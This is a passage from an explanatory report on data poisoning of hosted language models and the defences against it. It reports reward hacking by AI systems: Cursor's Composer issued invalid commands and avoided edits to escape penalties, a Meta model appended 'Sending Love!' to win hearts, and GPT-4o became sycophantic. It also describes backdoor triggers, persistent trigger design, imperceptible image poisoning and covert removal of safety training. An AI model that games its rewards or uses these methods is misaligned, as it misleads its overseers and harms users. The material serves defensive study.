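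### Does honest feedback dilute the attack?

One person is unlikely to supply a tenth of the ratings at a large service, but a much smaller share can still corrupt the model. Hillel and colleagues kept 100 poisoned examples of the fake financial news and added more and more clean ones. With 10,000 clean examples, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. They connect this result to a finding that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs in training data stays nearly constant as the dataset grows.

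Their explanation is that honest ratings mostly concern other things and so don't counteract the lie. A toy calculation shows how strong this effect can be. In it, the model's weights are a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training on one rating moves the point by one unit. If 100 dishonest ratings all push in the same direction, they move the point 100 units.

Now add 10,000 honest ratings that push in random directions, in a space of a million dimensions. The squares of a unit push's components add up to 1, so the average square along any one direction is one millionth. For independent random pushes, these averages add up, and the typical size of their total along the attacker's direction is the square root of the sum:

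√(10,000 / 1,000,000) = 0.1

So the honest ratings change the attacker's 100 units by about 0.1, and they are as likely to increase the attacker's effect as to reduce it. Together they move the model about √10,000 = 100 units, but almost entirely in other directions. It would take ten billion random ratings for their typical effect along the attacker's direction to match the attacker's own.

The calculation assumes that training uses every rating once, however many there are. The multiple-choice experiments worked this way, so adding clean data increased the number of training steps but didn't reduce the use of poisoned examples. Dilution works better if the supplier draws a fixed number of ratings from a larger set. If it picked 1,000 at random from the 10,100 in this example, only about ten dishonest ratings would be used in training.

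#### Why real feedback is not random

The toy calculation also assumes that honest people's pushes are unrelated to the attacker's. But people who ask about the stock market and see a false headline may downvote it, which pushes the model in almost the opposite direction. Even a slight shared tendency matters when there are many ratings. If each honest rating moved the model an average of 0.01 units against the attacker, 10,000 of them would cancel the attack, while the same average movement in the attacker's direction would double its effect.

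Ethayarajh and colleagues analysed what happens when people disagree about which of two answers is better. Under KTO's default settings, training makes the majority's answer more likely relative to the minority's. Under DPO, the minority's answer can remain more likely if the starting model strongly favoured it. With a 60–40 split and a β of 0.1, this requires the starting model to give the minority's answer at least 58 times the probability of the majority's.

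Honest majorities can protect a model only on subjects they rate. Han and colleagues found that Meta's hearts clustered in emotional conversations with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often used them to end a chat warmly. Few honest users will rate a statement about an invented animal or an exclusion in one small insurer's policy. An attacker can choose a subject with almost no opposing ratings, where the assumption of unrelated pushes is reasonable.

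Honest ratings can also push a model in a harmful direction. Meta's reward model sometimes gave low scores to answers that had rightly refused a request, because people rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the researchers kept all of it, including the adversarial examples, and relied on the separate safety score to correct the bias. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) shows a real conversation in which a user praised a chatbot for its answers to a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around its safety training. Even if the praise was sincere, training on it would teach the model to answer such prompts.

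### Correct ratings on altered images

Jian and Yang (2026) show in *DPOison-VL* that an attacker can poison a supplier's training data even if people check that the ratings are right. They attacked models that answer questions about images, which they trained with DPO. Every rating in their poisoned data was correct. They altered only the images, by amounts too small to notice easily.

In one experiment, the attacker wanted the model to describe red traffic lights as green. The poisoned examples were photographs of green lights, with "green" as the preferred answer and "red" as the rejected one. The attacker changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. A program chose the changes so that training on these examples would push the weights in nearly the same direction as training the model to call a red light green. The program calculated that direction from the model's weights.

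Adding poisoned pairs equal to 2% of a clean set of about 12,300 made the trained model, Qwen3-VL-2B, describe red lights as green in 98% of unaltered test photographs, while it was still right about 97% of the green ones. The same amount of poison made it identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden 80% of the time. Making it call red cars blue was harder, with a success rate of 66.5% at 5% poison. Random changes to the pixels had almost no effect, so the changes must be carefully calculated. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers worked about as well as altering the images in all three experiments, so the main advantage of altering them is concealment.

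This attacker needs more access than the one in *LLM Hypnosis*. Jian and Yang assume the attacker has the exact starting weights and can contribute complete examples, with an image and both answers. These assumptions fit a supplier that fine-tunes an open-weight model on outside contributors' data better than one that only collects thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. When the researchers used images made for one model to train three others, the attack succeeded between 12.5% and 59% of the time.

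Common filters were unreliable. Compressing the images largely stopped the attack with the cars but not the one with the politicians. When allowed to discard a tenth of the data, the best of three methods for spotting unusual images caught about 13% of the poisoned ones, compared with the 10% that discarding at random would have caught.

Jian and Yang also derive a condition that shows how the clean data's average push changes the amount of poison an attacker needs. Their proof guarantees that the model's preference will flip, on average over the images used to design the attack, if:

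poisoned examples / clean examples > (κ − c) / (p − κ)

Here c is the average push of the clean examples towards the attacker's goal, p is the average push of the poisoned ones, and κ is the push that the proof requires. The formula applies when κ lies between c and p. Suppose that p is 1 and κ is 0.1. If the clean data has no average push, the attacker needs more than one poisoned example for every nine clean ones. If the clean data pushes away from the attacker's goal by 0.1, the threshold rises to two for every nine. If it pushes towards the goal by 0.05, the threshold falls to one for every 18.

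This formula depends on the proportion of poisoned examples, whereas Hillel and colleagues found that their number mattered most. The two results are compatible because the proof and the experiments treat extra clean data differently. The proof assumes a fixed number of training steps, each of which averages over the whole dataset, so extra clean data dilutes the poison in every step. In the experiments, extra clean data added steps. A supplier therefore cannot judge how well dilution will protect it without knowing how its own training uses the data.

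### Failure without an attacker

If honest users share a bias, their ratings all skew in the same direction and can corrupt a model even without an attacker. The EU's AI Act mentions feedback loops as a risk in high-risk systems that keep learning.

Meta's experiment with hearts shows how this can happen. The researchers compared three versions of a model that differed only in how much predicted hearts counted in training. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In live tests, the version with a hearts weight of 0.1 got 9.7% more hearts than the one trained without them, and the version with a weight of 0.3 got 28% more. The 0.3 version's answers also became more "bubbly", and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. With too much emphasis on hearts, the model began ending its answers with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", which attracted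 hearts without improving the answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on a measure without doing what the measure is meant to capture.

Adding a new score also weakens the old ones. Helpfulness kept its weight of 0.7, but its share of the total fell from 70% when hearts had no weight to 54% at the highest setting (0.7 out of 1.3).

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two cases of reward hacking. In one, the training system discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, such as a malformed request to open a file. Failed tasks normally counted against the model, so it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail.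 The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

In the other case, Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no points for code it had not written. The engineers saw that the share of answers with edits was falling and changed the scoring. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch, because people using a tool for work soon notice when it stops helping. This is plausible for code, which either works or doesn't, but less convincing when the fault is something users enjoy.

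#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into that problem with GPT-4o, then the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made the model much more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

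The update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user added to the problem.

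OpenAI had tested the update in several ways. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally gave good results, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify the problem as sycophancy.

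OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of reaction that the new reward signal had trained the model to attract. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

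Meta's reward model has the same limitation. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the model's scores predicted changes in the rate of hearts with a correlation of 0.95. Meta could use the scores to foresee that users would like a new version less, but not to detect that they would like it for a bad reason. So Han and colleagues recommend using the model to approve releases only alongside checks on facts and safety.

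OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday, 27 April, that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour, which was quicker than replacing the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, to test for sycophancy and to give testers' impressions more weight. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it had expected the effects to be subtle, and promised to explain even small updates.

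A similar update to the insurer's model could make the assistant more likely to agree that a kitchen floor is covered. Policyholders would be pleased at first and might give it better ratings, so the insurer's satisfaction figures could improve until they filed claims. Restoring the old weights would fix the assistant, but it would not delete the ratings. The supplier's next round of training could bring the fault back unless the supplier also removed those ratings or changed how much they counted.

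## How can fine-tuning corrupt a model already in service?

Someone who can write fine-tuning examples has much more control over what a model learns than someone who can only rate its answers, because an example contains the answer itself, while a rating can only reward or punish an answer the model has already given. A bad example harms the users of whichever copy of the model is trained on it.

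### Whose model changes

Suppose the insurer wants its assistant to write like its claims staff. It buys sample conversations from a contractor and pays the supplier to fine-tune the model on them. If an outsider has slipped bad examples into the set, the insurer unknowingly poisons its own assistant, and its policyholders get bad answers.

A customer's fine-tuning can also weaken the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, even when nobody has tampered with the data. Sometimes this is an accident, and sometimes the customer wants a model that refuses less. Either way, the change affects the people who use that customer's product and anyone those users harm with it.

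The supplier's own fine-tuning can affect many more customers because it changes the model they all share. If the supplier trains on poisoned data, its next update delivers the resulting model to every customer on that version, including those that have never fine-tuned anything.

A customer's fine-tuning usually affects only that customer because the supplier can store the result as a separate adapter and apply it only to that customer's requests. An insurer's fine-tuning then doesn't change the answers a bank receives. This protection fails if the server loads the wrong adapter, or if the supplier merges a customer's adapter into the shared model or trains the shared model on customers' data.

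### How a model learns a backdoor

In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind, each example is a prompt x with an answer y that the model should learn to give. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of this loss over all the examples:

L = −log π_θ(y | x)

As in the DPO formula, π_θ(y | x) is the probability of the answer, so the loss falls as that answer becomes more likely. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds examples that pair prompts containing a trigger with the attacker's chosen answers. The data may then pair the same request with a normal answer when the trigger is absent and the attacker's answer when it is present. The model can fit both cases only by making its answer depend on the trigger.

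*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games" as a trigger. The clean examples paired harmful requests with refusals. The poisoned examples added the trigger to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. In the insurer's case, the trigger could be a phrase that a fraudster puts in a claim, and the planted answer could be a promise to pay.

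Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because their questions don't contain the trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, compared a backdoored version of the open-weight model Pythia-6.9B with the original on eight standard tests, and no score differed by more than about one percentage point. Testing with phrases that resemble the trigger may not help either. One of their backdoored Llama models gave harmful answers to 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, but behaved normally 93% of the time when the requests contained a similar-looking phrase instead.

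*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes backdoors triggered by a topic, such as a particular politician, or by the language of the question, rather than by a strange phrase. Ordinary users can set these off, so the attacker doesn't need to be present. If the trigger were German, every policyholder who wrote in German would activate the backdoor, and tests in English would not detect it.

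### How many examples does it take?

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to measure poison by percentage, which made large models look fairly safe, because even a small percentage of a huge dataset is a lot of text for an attacker to supply.

In their main experiment, they pre-trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per weight, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest. The rest, all in the two smallest sizes, got either 10 or 40 tokens per weight. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a made-up keyword and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to plant a harmless behaviour,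 in which the model produced gibberish whenever the keyword appeared.

The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the keyword meant the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 or 500 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents failed at every size. The 250 documents worked on both the smallest and largest models, although they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest's.

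#### The same pattern in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to what happens to a model in service, and the planted behaviour was worse. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. They fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples:

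success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

With 10 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of 19% in a dataset of 1,000 and 7% in one of 100,000. With 30, the rates are 80% and 76%, so the extra clean data makes little difference. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one is useful for showing the pattern but not for predicting what would happen to another model.

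They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, this time to switch from English to German when it saw the trigger. Whether they used 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned ones for a success rate above 80%. But the number needed is near-constant only while the training settings stay the same. With 1,000 examples, changing the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, changed the number needed from 20 to 90.

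This pattern probably occurs because clean examples never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to remove the model's learned response to it. Similarly, honest ratings fail to dilute a false claim about an obscure subject, probably because few of them concern that subject.

#### What does not follow

These results do not show that 250 documents are enough to corrupt every model or cause every kind of harmful behaviour. The largest model the researchers pre-trained had 13 billion weights. The AI company Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Earlier research had found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training than to make it produce gibberish. The fine-tuning experiments partly answer the doubt about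 more harmful behaviour, since they got past safety training with a modest number of examples, but they did so in an 8-billion-weight model and in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old.

### Do later updates remove a backdoor?

A hosted model goes through many rounds of training, and a backdoor is of little use to an attacker if the next round erases it. In some experiments, later training erased or weakened the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 corrective examples cut the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%. The researchers knew what the backdoor did, so they could write German questions with English answers to correct it. A supplier that doesn't know it has a backdoor couldn't do this.

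#### A trigger designed to last

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, designed a backdoor called P-Trojan to survive clean training. The idea is to choose a trigger for which learning the normal task also strengthens the backdoor. Let g_c be the gradient of the loss on clean examples, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and let g_b be the same for the backdoor examples. A step of clean training moves the weights by −ε g_c, where ε is a small positive number. For a small step, this changes the backdoor's loss by about:

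−ε (g_b · g_c) = −ε |g_b| |g_c| cos φ

If the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss is positive, a training step on clean data also reduces the backdoor loss. A program tried different trigger tokens and kept those that gave the highest cosine. To save computation, it compared gradients only at the model's last layer.

The researchers planted the backdoor in three small models while training them to judge whether short texts were positive or negative. The trigger made a model reply "sorry, I cannot answer that". They next trained each model on clean examples of the same task, as a cautious user might, then on mathematics and programming. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with an ordinary trigger made of rare tokens.

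| Model | Ordinary trigger: success at release | Ordinary trigger: after clean training on the same task | P-Trojan: success at release | P-Trojan: after both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 87% | 4% | 100% | 100% |

In the one comparison that Cui and colleagues report, the cosine was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for the ordinary trigger. This partly fits their explanation. Since 0.20 is positive, the clean training should have slightly strengthened the ordinary backdoor according to the formula, but the training weakened it. The formula covers one small step, and the gradients change as training goes on.

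The test conditions also helped the attack. The largest model had 1.5 billion weights, and the attacker used 2,000 poisoned examples alongside 5,000 ordinary ones, which the researchers count as a poison rate of 40%. For the two larger models, the later training on mathematics and programming also included 2,000 clean examples of the original task. Developers often mix in old examples so that a model doesn't forget what it has learned. Without them, P-Trojan's success rate on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67%. A supplier that tries to preserve a model's old abilities may therefore help to preserve a backdoor too. After all this training, the backdoored Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 41% in mathematics, compared with 59% for a clean model, a gap that might well make a tester suspicious.

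Fine-tuning can even activate a backdoor hidden in the base model. Li and colleagues describe an attack by Gloaguen and colleagues on models of up to 3 billion weights, which behaved normally until an unsuspecting user fine-tuned them on ordinary data. An insurer whose model began to misbehave this way would naturally blame its own training examples.

#### Poisoning two stages of training

Suppliers commonly fine-tune a model on example answers first and then on people's preferences. Sanderson and colleagues tested what happens when both sets of data contain poison. They used Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion weights. The first stage had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 in which the model refuses a harmful request. Poisoning 90 of those refusals (2%) made the trigger work more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training afterwards reduced that rate almost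 to zero, so a supplier that tested only the finished model would think the problem had gone.

The backdoor was dormant, and poison in the preference data could bring it back. In that data, the attacker swapped the preferred and rejected answers whenever the trigger was present. These are the results for Qwen3 1.7B when the second stage used DPO:

| Poisoned refusals in the first stage | Poisoned preference pairs in the second stage | Attack success |
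|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion", meaning each attack looks negligible when a supplier examines it alone. That description doesn't fit the second row, where poisoned preferences alone succeeded more than nine times in ten. Sanderson and colleagues also compare the attacks by adding the percentages, but these are shares of two different datasets, and 0.5% of the refusals is only about 22 examples.

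The description fits better when the second stage uses a reward model, as Meta did with heart reactions. Poisoning 5% of the preference data achieved almost nothing on its own, as did the poisoned refusals. Together they largely succeeded in the larger models, but not in Qwen3 1.7B.

These combined attacks all used the same trigger at both stages, so they represent a single attacker, or several who have agreed on a phrase. The researchers also tested separate attackers with different triggers, and neither attack made the other much stronger. They scored Llama's answers with a clean reward model, which gives harmful answers lower scores. The average was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the first-stage trigger and −5.23 with the DPO-stage trigger. The main danger therefore comes from someone with access to both datasets, such as a data company that sells a supplier both example answers and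 preference ratings. A supplier that checks each purchase separately could approve both datasets.

### Why would a developer choose poisoned data?

An attacker who can't get into a developer's systems might persuade the developer to obtain poisoned training data. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and look for training data that raises their models' scores. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, built poisoned datasets that both raise a model's score and plant a backdoor.

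They used two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, and three benchmarks. In the simplest version of the attack, the benchmark is genuine and the attacker supplies only a training set:

| Benchmark | Trigger and planted behaviour | Poison rate | Gain in score (Qwen, Gemma) | Attack success (Qwen, Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | Unusual labels on the answer options make the model choose the first option | 5% | 2.3, 3.6 points | 95.8%, 100% |
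| TweetEval, the sentiment of posts | Any post about AI counts as negative | 10% | 17.4, 20.6 points | 99.7%, 100% |
| FalseReject, unnecessary refusals | The model refuses harmless requests about preventing self-harm or overdoses | 2% | 37.3, 36.4 points | 91.7%, 99.7% |

The last row is the most troubling because a developer might use such data to stop its model from refusing reasonable questions, see the score rise by more than 36 points, and release a model that turns away people who need help.

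In other versions, the attacker poisons the benchmark's own test questions, and the developer trains on them to get a better score. Some developers first reword the questions and remove any that still closely resemble the originals. Even then, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time. Rewording removed triggers made of rare words or invisible characters but almost always kept a question's topic and the format of its answer options. The score rose in all 30 combinations of model, benchmark and version, and the backdoor worked between 82% and 100% of the time.

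Wu and colleagues measured the score gains against models that had no training for the benchmark, so clean data of the same kind might have raised the scores just as much. They ran each combination only once and did not test whether any developer would adopt the data. When they used DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning, the backdoor worked at most 30% of the time.

Scores can mislead developers of AI agents in the same way. Li and colleagues report that Boisvert and colleagues tampered with a tiny share of the recorded tasks used to train an agent. The agent acquired a backdoor but also got better at its work, so a developer would probably have counted the training as a success.

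### Damage without a trigger

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse for everyone who uses it, whatever they type. The insurer might fine-tune its assistant on hundreds of polite, helpful conversations and find that it answers dangerous questions it used to refuse. Li and colleagues confirmed in their own experiments that entirely harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training.

One explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so that the model starts with something like "I'm sorry". Further into an answer, a harmful continuation is about as likely as it was before safety training. If so, a customer's examples need to change only those first few tokens, and examples whose answers always begin by helping could plausibly do that.

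A customer who wants to remove the safety training has several ways to hide it from the supplier. The survey describes three that other researchers have tested:

- Xie and colleagues used only ten harmless questions. They first trained the model to refuse all of them, repeating this until it had learned the refusals too rigidly, and then trained it to answer the same questions normally. The model stopped refusing harmful requests as well. This worked on ten open and closed models, and no example contained anything for a filter to find.
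- Halawi and colleagues taught GPT-4 a simple code through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, then trained it on harmful questions and answers written in that code. The model went on refusing harmful requests in plain English, so it passed the supplier's checks.
- Murphy and colleagues mixed a very small share of harmful examples, written in the style of jailbreak prompts, into harmless data. They tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and nearly all of them became highly compliant.

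These customers corrupt only their own copies, but the supplier still has reason to care because its computers produce the harmful answers.

#### Emergent misalignment

Training on one narrow subject can also change a model's behaviour on others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of insecure computer code. When asked open questions about power, harm and society, the models then gave misaligned answers, meaning answers at odds with the values their developers had tried to teach them. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains in its review of the research that this differs from a jailbreak because the model may still refuse a directly harmful request. A supplier that tested only for refusals could therefore miss the change.

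According to the same review, later experiments produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. It appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, even when the researchers trained a single adapter of width 1, which has only 8,192 numbers for a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Chua and colleagues also produced the effect in reasoning models by training them with a backdoor.

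The resulting misalignment is broad, but Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that it varied a good deal from one question to another. They looked at activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Narrow training shifted these in similar ways for training prompts and unrelated test questions, which may be how the bad behaviour spreads. The original model's activations also helped predict which answers would become misaligned after training.

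Flawed training examples of one kind can cause faults in the insurer's assistant on other subjects. If the contractor's conversations contained careless financial advice, the insurer would need to test the assistant on more than financial questions. A supplier that fine-tunes its shared model on a specialised dataset faces the same risk on a larger scale. These experiments don't show how often this happens with mostly good data, because the researchers deliberately chose data that was bad throughout.

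### The state of the defences

Most defences need access that only the supplier has. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, groups them by stage. Before training, a developer can look for and remove suspicious examples. During training, it can favour examples that seem reliable, and afterwards it can search the model for a backdoor or try to train it away. Methods used during and after training require access to the weights. The insurer can see only the text the model returns. Li and colleagues note that defences with less access can generally detect and repair less.

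*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends keeping records of where data came from and including trigger-like inputs in safety tests. It also recommends scanning adapters before merging them, and comparing each fine-tuned model with its base model on safety, privacy and usefulness. This comparison should be good at finding weakened refusals, which show up without a trigger, but it is much less likely to find a backdoor.

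One defence suits hosted models particularly well. The supplier adds a few safety examples to the customer's data, each beginning with a secret string of 150 random tokens, and later puts the same string in front of every request. The string is in effect a backdoor that makes the model behave safely. In experiments that Li and colleagues describe, 11 examples restored safety almost to its original level. The supplier must keep the string secret and control the input, which a host can do. The defence would probably not stop the model from making a planted promise to pay a claim, because the examples teach it to refuse dangerous requests rather than to read insurance policies correctly.

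Other methods try to make a model resistant before any customer fine-tunes it, but they tend to be fragile. RepNoise, for example, can fail after a small change in the learning rate, or when the harmful data differs slightly from the kind it was built to resist. Detecting triggers during use can produce false alarms. Cui and colleagues tried a detector that caught 99% of the inputs containing their trigger but also flagged 10% of clean ones. At an insurer, that error rate would affect many honest policyholders.

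Li and colleagues tested attacks and defences under the same conditions and found that defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another. Attacks that edit a few weights directly had worked on older models but had less effect on recent open-weight ones. A backdoor that had reportedly spread from one language to others in larger models did not spread in models of 1 billion to 4 billion weights. A supplier can't safely assume that a published result about an attack or a defence applies to its own model.

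### What access does the attacker need?

All these experiments begin with the attacker already holding something valuable, and what that is varies a good deal.

| Experiment | What the attacker controls | Who might have that access |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pre-training | Documents in the training text | Anyone whose web pages the developer collects |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Complete examples, including the answers | A contractor who writes examples, or the customer |
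| Cui and colleagues | The whole model until its release | A dishonest developer, or someone who republishes an open-weight model |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Examples and preference data at separate stages | A company that sells both, or an insider |
| Wu and colleagues | A benchmark or a training set | The person who publishes it |

Poisoning a customer's data looks fairly practical, because the insurer's contractor would have the access that the fine-tuning experiments assume. A supplier's shared model is harder to poison. Souly and colleagues say that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who produce fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of planting text on the web. They also say that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from planting the data to a backdoor that survives realistic later training.

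The experiments on commercial fine-tuning services do not fill that gap. Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo as paying customers, by uploading their own bad examples. This changed only their own version of the model.

Anthropic argues that getting access to the training data was always a bigger problem for attackers than the number of documents. An attacker who could be sure of getting one web page into the data could make that page longer. If that is right, a supplier gains little protection from an enormous dataset, but a good deal from knowing who wrote each part of it.

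## Which safeguards can a supplier apply, and what does each one miss?

A supplier can apply about a dozen safeguards between collecting data for an update and running the new version for its customers. One is knowing who wrote the training data. Some safeguards protect the model's integrity, meaning that the model in service is the one the supplier approved. Others check whether the approved model behaves well. If a supplier unknowingly trains a model on poisoned examples and nobody alters it afterwards, its integrity is intact, but it may still generate a promise to pay a fraudster's claim.

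Suppose the insurer's supplier wants a new version that is better at answering questions about household damage. The supplier would use the safeguards in roughly this order.

### Collecting the data

The supplier can record where each rating and example came from, when it arrived and how engineers changed it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) also recommends recording the mixture weights, which set how often training draws on each source. In its example, 80% of the data comes from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Someone who changed those shares could increase a poisoned source's influence on the model without altering any data.

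Records are mainly useful after something has gone wrong. If the supplier learns that a contractor was dishonest, it can look up which examples the contractor wrote and which versions of the model were trained on them. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) asks developers to document public training data for this reason, since they will probably discover poison only after training, "if at all". Records don't stop anyone from writing bad examples. An AI bill of materials is a structured list of a system's parts and their origins, but OWASP says "it blocks nothing until an organization builds a gate" that uses it.

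A record of a web address is weaker than a record of the content at that address. The image dataset LAION-400M lists addresses instead of containing the pictures, so whoever controls an address can swap the picture after someone has checked it. The supplier can catch the swap by storing a cryptographic hash of each picture, which is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same checksum.

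#### Limiting one account's influence

The supplier can cap the number of ratings it uses from each account. In the fake-news experiment by Hillel and colleagues, 100 dishonest ratings were enough to make a model usually choose the false headline. An attacker would need 20 accounts to supply that many under a cap of five ratings per account, and 100 accounts under a cap of one, which is still feasible if accounts are free. The cap works better when opening an account costs money or requires proof of identity, but then fewer honest people will sign up. The cap also discards ratings from the most active honest users.

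The closest requirement in the UK code is for controls on a model's programming interface, such as limits on how fast anyone can send requests, so that an attacker can't "rapidly poison a model". Such limits would slow an attacker who sends many ratings at once, but wouldn't stop one who sends five a day.

#### Screening

Next, the supplier can look for poison in the data it has collected. OWASP lists several methods, including activation clustering, which groups examples by the numbers the model computes internally while processing them. Examples that share a trigger may form a separate group. Another method, Reject on Negative Impact, measures whether an example makes the model perform worse. It would probably miss most backdoors, since they barely change the model's scores on ordinary inputs.

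A filter that removes most poisoned examples may still do little to stop an attack. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, and that a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean ones. It flags 90 poisoned examples and 999 clean ones, so reviewers must read about 12 flagged examples to find each poisoned one. According to the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama experiments, reducing the number of poisoned examples from 100 to 10 cuts the attack's success rate from 86% to 7%. But if the filter catches only 70%, 30 poisoned examples remain and the success rate is still 76%.

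OWASP warns that attackers can make poisoned examples resemble normal ones, and experiments support this. The best filter against Jian and Yang's altered images did barely better than discarding examples at random, and the ten harmless questions that Xie and colleagues used to remove a model's refusals contained nothing for a filter to detect. A stricter filter would also discard rare but valid examples, such as honest questions about unusual kinds of damage. OWASP suggests two thresholds, one for discarding an example and a lower one for asking a person to review it.

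### Keeping customers apart

The supplier can store each customer's data, adapters and agent memory separately and give access only to the people and programs that need it. Poisoned data from one customer then usually harms only that customer, but poison in the shared base model still affects every customer.

Caches of earlier results need the same separation. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that one manipulated entry could affect many users. Giving each customer a separate cache limits the spread but makes the service somewhat slower, because customers can no longer reuse each other's results.

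For agent memory, OWASP recommends recording who or what wrote each entry, restricting which agents can write to which part of the store, and quarantining entries that fail a check. In its example of the invented return policy, the simplest protection would have been to stop the agent that reads customers' messages from writing to the store of company policies. But that agent could then no longer add useful things it learned from customers. The checks also take storage and slow the agent down.

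### Requiring a second person's approval

Requiring two people to approve every change protects against one dishonest employee or one stolen password. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends this for the code that defines a model. OWASP recommends that different people write, review and deploy the materials that shape an agent's behaviour, including system prompts, collections of human ratings and the scoring rules used in training. Two-person review has been a demanding standard in ordinary software. SLSA, a 2021 framework for grading how securely an organisation produces software, put it in the top level, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026).

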